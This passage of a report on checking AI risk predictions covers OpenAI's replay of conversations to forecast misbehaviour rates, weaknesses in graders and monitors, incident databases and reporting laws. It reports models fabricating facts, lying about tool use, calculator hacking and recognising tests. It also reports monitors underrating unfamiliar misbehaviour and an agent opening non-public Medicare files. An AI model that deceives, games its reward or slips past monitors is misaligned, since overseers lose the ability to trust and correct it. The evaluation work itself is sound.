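If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, predictions of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. This measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which suits best estimates. Conservative estimates need different rules, which a later section covers. The measure fails when either rate is zero, so OpenAI replaces *K* events in *N* conversations with (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1). No events in 200,000 conversations then counts as 0.25 per 100,000.

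For its formal tests, OpenAI used a logarithmic score. If the predicted rate is *p* and the behaviour appears in *K* of *N* conversations, the score is

−[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are again better, and on average a forecaster gets the best score by predicting the true rate. But common behaviours dominate the score. If a tool predicts half the true rate for two behaviours, and one is a hundred times as common as the other, the error on the common one adds about a hundred times as much to the score.

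### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test in full. The researchers pick users' messages at random and have the unreleased model write the next reply, given the conversation so far. A grader, another language model with written instructions, flags replies that contain a particular kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model to measure the outcome.

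In most safety tests, models can often tell that they are being tested. Using real conversations helps with this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of the conversations from each traditional group of tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to Williams and colleagues, about 200,000 conversations each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The 20 behaviours include 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and praise for extremism. Most of the rest are forms of deception or evasion, such as "fabricated facts", in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

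The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler predictions. One was the previous model's rate. The other was based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. For each behaviour, the researchers fitted a line to the results of three earlier models and used it to convert a model's failures on these prompts into a predicted rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the method covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. For extremism, the three earlier models had never failed on the prompts, so there were no failures to base the line on.

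Only the GPT-5.4 predictions were blind, because the researchers already had the outcomes for the earlier models. OpenAI registered its first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20. The period it used to measure the outcome had ended on March 26, but according to the paper, nobody on the study team looked at the results until April 21. The new predictions were therefore also blind, though outsiders have to trust the team's account of when it saw the results.

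The researchers found two mistakes after seeing the results. One had made the challenging-prompts predictions worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both had made the simulation look better by comparison, and the paper corrects them.

| Predictions | Beat previous rates | Beat challenging prompts |
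|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 behaviours (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after release but blind | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here p is the chance of an average score at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. By the usual standard of 0.05, the simulation never beat the previous rates. It beat the challenging prompts in the last two rows, but Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they changed the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The predictions made before the release did not pass either test.

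### How accurate the predictions were

In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour's real rate would rise or fall from one model to the next 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for challenging prompts. These figures cover only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* repeated both figures but left out the weaker results across all cases.

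| Cases | Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, three releases | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All cases, three releases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All cases, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The last two rows are counts from the paper's list of cases. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind predictions, the two methods predicted the direction of change equally well. Challenging prompts missed three of the 13 large changes because every model had a perfect score on extremism, which left no rise or fall to predict. Without extremism, the simulation would be right on 9 of 10 large changes and challenging prompts on 7.

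A developer cannot use the 92 per cent figure to judge how far to trust a particular prediction, because nobody can know before a release which rates will change by 1.5 times. The bottom row of the table is more useful for that. When the simulation predicted a large change, it got the direction right in ten of 12 cases, still clearly better than challenging prompts did on the same cases. Over all 20 behaviours, including those that challenging prompts do not cover, it got the direction of large changes right 84 per cent of the time.

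Counting only behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 also makes the previous rate easier to beat, because it is then always wrong by at least that much. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the observed rate than the previous rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but for only three of the other nine.

OpenAI puts the median multiplicative error across its predictions at 1.5 and warns that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. On the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, the previous rates, used as predictions, also have a median error of about 1.5. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rates. Both are high mainly because some behaviours are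 a hundred times as common as others.

The simulation was much better for some behaviours and much worse for others.

| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 replies) | Predicted | Observed | Previous model | Simulation's error | Previous rate's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
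| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, whereas a forecast that assumed the previous rate would have missed it. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when in fact its rate tripled. The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. A developer who assumes such predictions are unbiased could therefore approve a release that turns out worse than expected.

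The formal comparison with the previous rates depended heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have the better average score if fabricated facts were left out, but would do much worse if lying about tools were left out instead. The result is better evidence that 20 behaviours were too few to distinguish the two methods than that the methods are equally good.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any gap between those replies and its real behaviour must come from the replay or from chance, because the model and the conversations are the same. They found that the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have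 since fixed this difference.

Before a release, any developer can run this check by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. If the replay produces 5 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour that occurs 50 times per 100,000 in deployment, nobody should rely on its prediction for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes this comparison for GPT-5.4 and states that the estimates sometimes have "significant biases".

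Observed rates also change while a model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during that period than it changed between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions. A prediction's apparent accuracy can therefore depend on the fortnight in which it is tested, which is a reason to register the exact dates.

AI agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate those systems' responses for about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI's internal coding agents. When a third model was asked to pick out the real version, it chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A realistic imitation may still predict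 the wrong rates, and the paper gives predictions for GPT-5.5 in this setting but no observed rates to compare with them.

### Errors that prediction and outcome share

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed conversations and the real ones. Using the same grader makes the two rates comparable, but the grader's mistakes can cancel out in the comparison and go unnoticed. Two hypothetical graders illustrate this (all rates are per 100,000).

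| Grader's mistake | True rate in replay | True rate after release | Measured in replay | Measured after release | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half of all cases | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrongly flags 40 harmless replies | 2 | 10 | 42 | 50 | 5 | 1.2 |

The grader that misses half the cases leaves the error unchanged, so the study would look sound even though the model misbehaves twice as often as reported. The grader with false alarms is worse for validation because it makes a fivefold error look small. In both cases, the study would show that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag, but it would also need evidence that the grader is right to show that OpenAI can predict misbehaviour.

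Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from imperfect graders, which OpenAI had validated for earlier work. Some graders also read the model's private reasoning, so they could miss deception by a model that learned to hide its intentions. Mistakes that affect one model more than another would not cancel. OpenAI suspects this happened with GPT-5.5, because removing personal details from conversations may have led the grader to flag facts as fabricated when they were not.

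Evaluators can test a grader on cases where they know the answer. OpenAI did this for the monitor it uses on its internal coding agents. People had labelled 21 real transcripts as serious misbehaviour, and the monitor rated them as serious 97.6 per cent of the time over repeated runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69 per cent. When OpenAI removed the description of a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases of that type as serious, although it still gave most of them a lower warning level. A monitor that does well on familiar misbehaviour may therefore underrate a new kind.

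The conversations have a similar problem. The study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data. If people ask riskier questions in temporary chats, the predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour would both be too low, but they would still match.

OpenAI also chose the behaviours, ran the graders and holds the data. To its credit, it reported results unfavourable to its own method, but nobody outside the company can repeat the main study. An outside auditor with access to the data could hold the registered predictions and draw the sample of real conversations.

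These rates measure misbehaviour, not harm, so the largest error need not be the most serious. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking probably mattered little to users, while the smaller error on extremism could have mattered a great deal. To test an estimate of harm, someone would have to find out what happened to users after the replies. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.5 also leave out the safeguards that operate alongside the model, which OpenAI expects to stop some of the bad replies. Multiplying the predicted rates by the harm per reply would therefore overstate the harm.

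### A version for outsiders

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could make similar predictions without OpenAI's private data. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. A GPT-5 grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with rates from real use.

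The predictions were rough but informative. For the three models in the main paper, the average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the follow-up, about 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Predictions this accurate can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they would not show whether a new model had doubled the rate.

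The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving tool use or longer tasks. This is to be expected, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were a single greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to check for harassment, but should not rely on it for an AI agent that sends emails or edits files.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking and one from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic, agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models. This part of the study only compares their method with another tool, because the researchers had no data on how the other companies' models behaved in real use. An OpenAI model was the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". Replacing it with another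 OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both could favour OpenAI's models in the same way.

### When nothing goes wrong

The rarest behaviours may not appear in a test at all. If a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent conversations, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures:

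95 per cent upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. With no failures in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. With none in a million, it could be as high as 3 in a million. The rule is only a rough approximation for small samples. After ten years without a disaster, it gives an upper bound of 30 per cent a year, while the exact figure is 26 per cent.

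If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. They warn that this might still miss failures that arise only when a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

The *n* in the rule is the number of chances to fail, which can be much smaller than the number of tests. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated using its newest model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review. If every task gave it a chance to, the upper bound is about one in 18,000. If only 1,000 tasks did, the bound is one in 333. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures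 does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6 / *n*. In its search for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, OpenAI assumed that its auditing process would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. It found none, and concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. That limit is nearly seven times higher than 3 / *n*, because OpenAI required ten cases for detection instead of one and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The limit depends on the assumption about the auditing process, and the evidence for that assumption is that the process once found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

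Checking a grader by hand has the same limit. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen replies that the grader passed and find nothing wrong, the grader could still be missing 100 cases per 100,000. In OpenAI's study, 15 of the 20 behaviours had measured rates lower than that. Reviewers would learn more from replies that a different grader flagged, or from conversations on subjects where misbehaviour is common. They would still need to check some ordinary conversations to see what both graders miss.

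## Using incident records as evidence of outcomes

OpenAI could count its models' misbehaviour because it has the conversation logs. Most validators have no such logs and must compare a tool's estimates with incident records that other people collected for other purposes. Those records leave out many incidents, which tend to differ from the recorded ones.

### What the records contain

A validator needs four things from a record.

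| Needed | Purpose | What databases built from news reports usually supply |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Counting how often the predicted incident happened | Incidents that someone reported, sometimes more than once |
| Harm | Checking the consequence estimate | Journalists' accounts, and ratings drawn from them |
| Exposure | Turning a count into a rate | Almost nothing |
| Dates | Assigning each event to the right period | The date of each article, and often that of the incident |

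Exposure is the number of chances for harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the MIT tracker's data as of June 2026. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, a year and notes on missing information, but the paper describes no field for how much people used the system.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it, and get that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through 70 per cent of the incidents that reached it, only about 12 per cent would pass all six. Databases will probably include a chatbot's shocking reply that spreads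 on social media, but omit a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

Counts also depend on how a database finds its reports. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the count could fall just because a few of them lost interest. The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically and may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so one incident can appear several times.

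### How counts can mislead

The number of incidents can rise while the technology becomes safer. Mengesha and colleagues show this for self-driving cars in the United States, using the crash reports that companies must file.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles driven (millions) | 57 | 187 | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

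A validator who looked only at the crash count would wrongly reject a tool that had predicted a falling crash rate. The mileage is less certain than the crash count, because the researchers estimated it from an industry association's totals and milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. But if the 2024 figures are right, the rate fell unless the cars drove fewer than about 109 million miles in 2025. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the 2025 mileage estimate were off by a large amount.

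Partial reporting can make an accurate tool look worse than an inaccurate one. Suppose a tool predicts 200 incidents and 200 happen, but only 60 reach the database. The tool appears to have overestimated the total by more than three times, while another tool that predicted 70 looks almost right. If the developers adjust the first tool to match the database, they will make it less accurate.

Fraud records may be much less complete. Mengesha and colleagues cite research finding that about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a US consumer organisation). At that rate, an accurate prediction of the number of victims would be about 21 times the number of complaints. The surveys behind the figure date from 2005 to 2017, so the rate for AI scams could be quite different.

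Records can also overstate the harm per incident, because dramatic cases are more likely to make the news. Suppose 100 incidents cost 10,000 dollars each and ten cost 1 million each, and the database contains five of the small ones and eight of the large ones. The average cost in the database is then about 619,000 dollars, while the average across all 110 incidents is 100,000.

| | True figure | In the database |
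|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 110 | 13 |
| Average loss | 100,000 dollars | 619,000 dollars |
| Total loss | 11 million dollars | 8.05 million dollars |

The database contains less than an eighth of the incidents and its average loss is six times too high, but its total loss is only 27 per cent too low. A validator could use records like these to test an estimate of total losses better than an estimate of the number of incidents or the average loss.

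Failed attacks are especially hard to find in incident records. Mengesha and colleagues looked at data on large financial organisations from Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches. Confirmed breaches made up about 87 per cent of recorded incidents in one year and 96 per cent in the next. The researchers think this is because firms deal with failed attacks internally and seldom report them. Someone who used these records to test a model's estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds would wrongly conclude that nearly every attack does.

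### A check against California's crash reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much anyone can infer from the AI Incident Database alone. They borrowed from health agencies the practice of classifying an epidemic by phase when case counts are unreliable. Their six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The method adjusts the counts for late reports and, where the data allow, for exposure and media attention. It then assigns each month a phase based on the adjusted figure's level and whether it is rising.

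Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where researchers can check the result, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers applied the same rules to 75 incidents from the database and to the DMV's collision reports, then compared the phases month by month.

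The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant one. A program that looks for abrupt changes found five in the DMV series and three in the database series, but only two of them coincided.

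Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54 per cent of months, which put those months in a phase that the DMV series never entered. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about 13 times, compared with roughly eight expected by chance, which is still a weak result. Unlike the DMV series, the database also included incidents outside California and incidents with Teslas under human supervision, so the test does not isolate the effect of relying on news reports. The paper's dates also need checking because it gives 85 months for January 2019 to February 2025, a period of 74 months.

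Abraham and colleagues then asked what a knowledgeable person could learn by reading the incident reports. They set aside the Tesla incidents, focused on California, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. They say this recovered two of the most important changes in the DMV series. The closest changes the program found in that series were in December 2021, six months before Cruise's arrival, and August 2023, two months before the October incident.

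This demonstration is promising, but it was not blind. The same paper contains the DMV results, and no independent panel read the reports without seeing those results. The reading also relied on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in risk come mainly from changes in mileage. A validator can't use that assumption to test a tool that predicts crashes per mile, because the test needs to be able to detect a rise in the crash rate. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

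The study's severity measure was even weaker. It used a database field for an incident's overall impact on national security, and 72 of the 75 incidents were rated in the two lowest levels. No incident was rated Severe, although the data covered a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Neither death was among the three incidents rated Substantial, which included a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. The researchers recommend scales from road safety, such as one that runs from property damage to death. A validator should check what a severity field was meant to measure before using it as a reference.

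### Recorded harm as a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases only to set a minimum, arguing that the true amount of harm can't be less than what people have already recorded. To estimate the actual amount, they first define who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best available source for each. Direct measurements such as crash filings rank highest, followed by combinations of partial sources and then by ranges given by experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate.

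One case concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Each conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it counts as an event.

To find the minimum, a language model searched the AI Incident Database and counted two such events in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each summarise many cases. One was an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That is not a count of bad replies, so 10,014 may not be a true minimum. A search of the OECD's monitor found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

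To estimate the actual amount, the researchers combined ChatGPT's user numbers, market share and proportion of users in the United States with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated the share of bad replies from OpenAI's test results for successive models, which implied 60 per cent until July 2025 and 8 per cent from October.

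| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Under the framework, this pattern counts as "mitigating" because exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. If both had risen, it would have counted as "escalating". In a simulation that allows for errors in the four estimates, "mitigating" has a weight of 59 per cent, "unclassifiable" 32 per cent and "escalating" 10 per cent.

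The direction is plausible, but the totals are probably too high, because OpenAI's tests used conversations it describes as challenging, and chatbots presumably do better in easier ones. The weights are also rough, because they depend on the researchers' guesses about the size of the errors, and the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent. The harm figure is actually the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad replies, so an error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate.

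The 4 million comes from a chain of assumptions, so a validator should not treat it as an observed outcome. Comparing a tool's estimate with it would only compare two models. The minimum is closer to an observation, but it can only show that an estimate is too low. For example, four deaths confirmed by coroners would show that an estimate of at most two is wrong, but not whether an estimate of 100 is too high.

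### Late reports

Even an incident that becomes known may be discovered too late for the test. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September 10, at least ten weeks later. If a validator had counted the second quarter's incidents at the end of August, using what the government knew then, the count would have missed this one. A tool that had predicted such an incident would have scored worse than it should have.

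In the self-driving car data, articles appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. The average is high because a few articles came very late. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay curve, which implies that about 59 per cent of reports appear within a month and 82 per cent within six months.

Validators can correct for known reporting delays by dividing the number of reports so far by the share that normally arrives by then. If 12 incidents from a given month have been reported a month later, and 60 per cent of reports usually arrive by that point, the estimated number that will eventually be reported is 12 / 0.6 = 20. This works only if the delays stay similar. Delays measured for car crashes on public streets would be a poor guide to delays for an agent that opens files without anyone noticing. The correction also can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports.

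### When a warning prevents the harm

A correct warning can look wrong if people act on it. Suppose a tool gives each of 20 AI products a 40 per cent chance of causing an incident this year, and about eight would cause one if nobody intervened. A regulator inspects all 20, and the repairs that follow prevent three-quarters of the incidents. Only two products then cause one, so the tool's estimate looks four times too high, even though it was right about what would have happened without the inspections.

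Action after an incident can distort the records in the same way. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of the death in 2018. Abraham and colleagues compared the six months before and after, and the database series fell, mostly because the cars were off the road. When Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV's records fell to almost none, but the database series rose because of extra press coverage. Neither change in the series was statistically significant, but a validator using only that series could have drawn the wrong conclusion about both events.

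If the protective action only reduces use, comparing rates solves much of the problem. If it also makes each use safer, the validator needs to know what would have happened without it. A regulator that can't inspect all 20 products at once could choose the first ten at random. The tool's 40 per cent estimate should then hold for the other ten, at least until they are inspected. Developers can also register two predictions in advance, one for if the regulator acts and one for if it doesn't.

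Developers can also excuse false alarms by claiming that the warnings prevented incidents. A developer who claims this should be able to show that someone acted on the warning and that the action removed a real danger. If inspectors examined all 20 products and found nothing to repair, the inspections probably did not prevent six incidents.

### What reporting laws provide

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but most of the reports will be of little use to outside validators.

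| Rule | What companies must report | Status in October 2026 | Use for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on automated driving | Certain crashes with the system in use | In force since 2021 | Good counts, but mileage must come from elsewhere |
| California's rules for testing self-driving cars | Collisions and yearly mileage | In force | Counts and exposure for one state |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | In force since January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
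| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 | No duty to combine or publish the reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | Takes effect in January 2027 | No duty to publish |

**European Union.** Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticised the definition as vague, which could lead two companies to report different things. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the start date, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according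 to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

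**California.** SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, so reports can still arrive late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says a report must include the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The list omits the number of users and the cost of the harm. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even the versions that legislators receive may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

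*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also lists China and South Korea among the jurisdictions with reporting mandates as of November 2025. China's rules require companies to notify the government of "illegal content", which is a different category from harm.

The agencies that receive confidential reports could still use them for validation. A tool's developer could register a prediction with California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects the SB 53 reports, and the office could publish the tool's score without releasing the reports. But these incidents will probably be rare, and only a handful of companies have to report them, so testing a tool would take years even with a complete record.

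Voluntary reports could fill some of the gaps, but Wei and Heim warn that a voluntary system run by a regulator would not work if fear of fines deterred people from reporting. US aviation has a voluntary system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. A similar system for AI could reveal kinds of failure that companies would otherwise hide. It would be less suitable for measuring how often failures occur, because the number of reports would depend on people's willingness to report.

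### Correcting for missing incidents

The best correction is to choose a question that validators can answer from mandatory reports. A validator testing a tool on self-driving cars can restrict both the prediction and the outcome to collisions on California's roads, then divide the collision counts by the reported mileage. The result applies to fewer cases, but missing reports and exposure data will affect it much less.

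Where reporting is voluntary, validators can estimate the reporting rate by comparing two lists, a method epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose insurers have 40 claims for a certain kind of incident, and 12 of those incidents also appear in a news database. The database therefore contains 30 per cent of the insured incidents. If it has 60 incidents altogether and the same rate applies to the rest, the true total is about 60 / 0.3 = 200.

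Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Large losses are more likely to lead to both a claim and a news story, which raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the overlap were 20 instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 120. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a particularly poor pair, because they probably draw on many of the same news stories.

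Since the reporting rate is uncertain, validators should use a range rather than a single corrected count. If between 20 and 40 per cent of incidents reach the database, its 60 incidents imply a true total of 150 to 300. Even a rough correction like this can change which prediction looks better, because 70 is closer than 200 to the raw count, but only 200 falls within the corrected range. Validators should fix the range before they see the tool's estimate. Otherwise, someone could defend almost any prediction above 60 by choosing a convenient reporting rate.

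Validators can correct the losses for missing incidents by estimating separate reporting rates for small and large losses, if the two lists have enough incidents of each size. Multiplying the recorded losses by the factor used to correct the number of incidents would assume that the missing incidents caused losses as large as the recorded ones, when many were probably smaller.

The reporting rate can also change during the test. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime included a section on AI for the first time, and Mengesha and colleagues note that about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI. There is no such figure for 2024, so a reader could mistake the change in record-keeping for a rise in AI-related crime. A validator should therefore save a dated copy of the database, note any changes to its rules or sources, and estimate the reporting rate separately for each period.

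## Testing estimates of events that have not happened

Correcting for missing reports doesn't help test estimates of events that have not happened. No one is known to have caused an epidemic with an AI system's help, so a tool's estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic can't be checked against real cases.

A validator can still run four partial tests. The first uses a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for something people can't measure.

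| Test | What the validator does | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on proxies | Has the tool estimate similar quantities whose true values are known | The tool is accurate for those quantities | The accuracy may not carry over to harm |
| Response to evidence | Adds, removes or changes information | The estimates depend on the evidence | They may move by the wrong amount |
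| Agreement with expert panels | Puts the same questions to human experts | The estimates are ones that experts would give | The experts may be wrong |
| Experiments on single parts | Measures one factor in the model directly | That factor is about right under the experiment's conditions | The other factors, or the way they fit together |

Lorenz and Fritz applied the first three tests to their panels of simulated experts. They consider the first two necessary, so a tool that fails either is unreliable. They count agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

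### Accuracy on proxies

Lorenz and Fritz used AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks as proxies. SaferAI uses two of these benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, in its risk models. In the third, CyberGym, agents try to write working exploits for 1,507 software vulnerabilities. For each prediction, the researchers hid one score and showed the panel of five simulated experts the remaining scores with descriptions of the agents. They then asked each expert for the missing score and averaged the answers. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1.

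| Benchmark | Correlation with the true scores | Mean error (percentage points) | Mean error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 4.5 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 5.6 | 16.7 |

A panel that ran on Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well, with mean errors of 4.9 to 6.1 points. But guessing the average is easy to beat. Someone who knew only that a company's newer models usually score higher than its older ones would probably beat it too, so a rule based on that pattern would be a stricter comparison.

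The correlation for BountyBench is less impressive than it looks because scores differ so much between kinds of task. The agents fixed between 25 and 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities but never detected more than 12.5 per cent, so simply guessing the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged only 0.71.

The language models might also have remembered published scores rather than estimated them. Lorenz and Fritz checked this by asking for the Cybench scores without showing the models any other scores. GPT-5.1's mean error rose from 4.5 points to 18.9. When they counted only agents whose results came out after GPT-5.1's training data ended, its error was 5.3 points. Remembered scores therefore explain little of the panel's accuracy.

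An average error of 5 percentage points is small for an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. But risk models also include steps that rarely succeed, and they multiply the probabilities of the steps together. If attackers complete a step 2 per cent of the time and the panel estimates 7 per cent, that error alone makes the expected loss 3.5 times what it should be.

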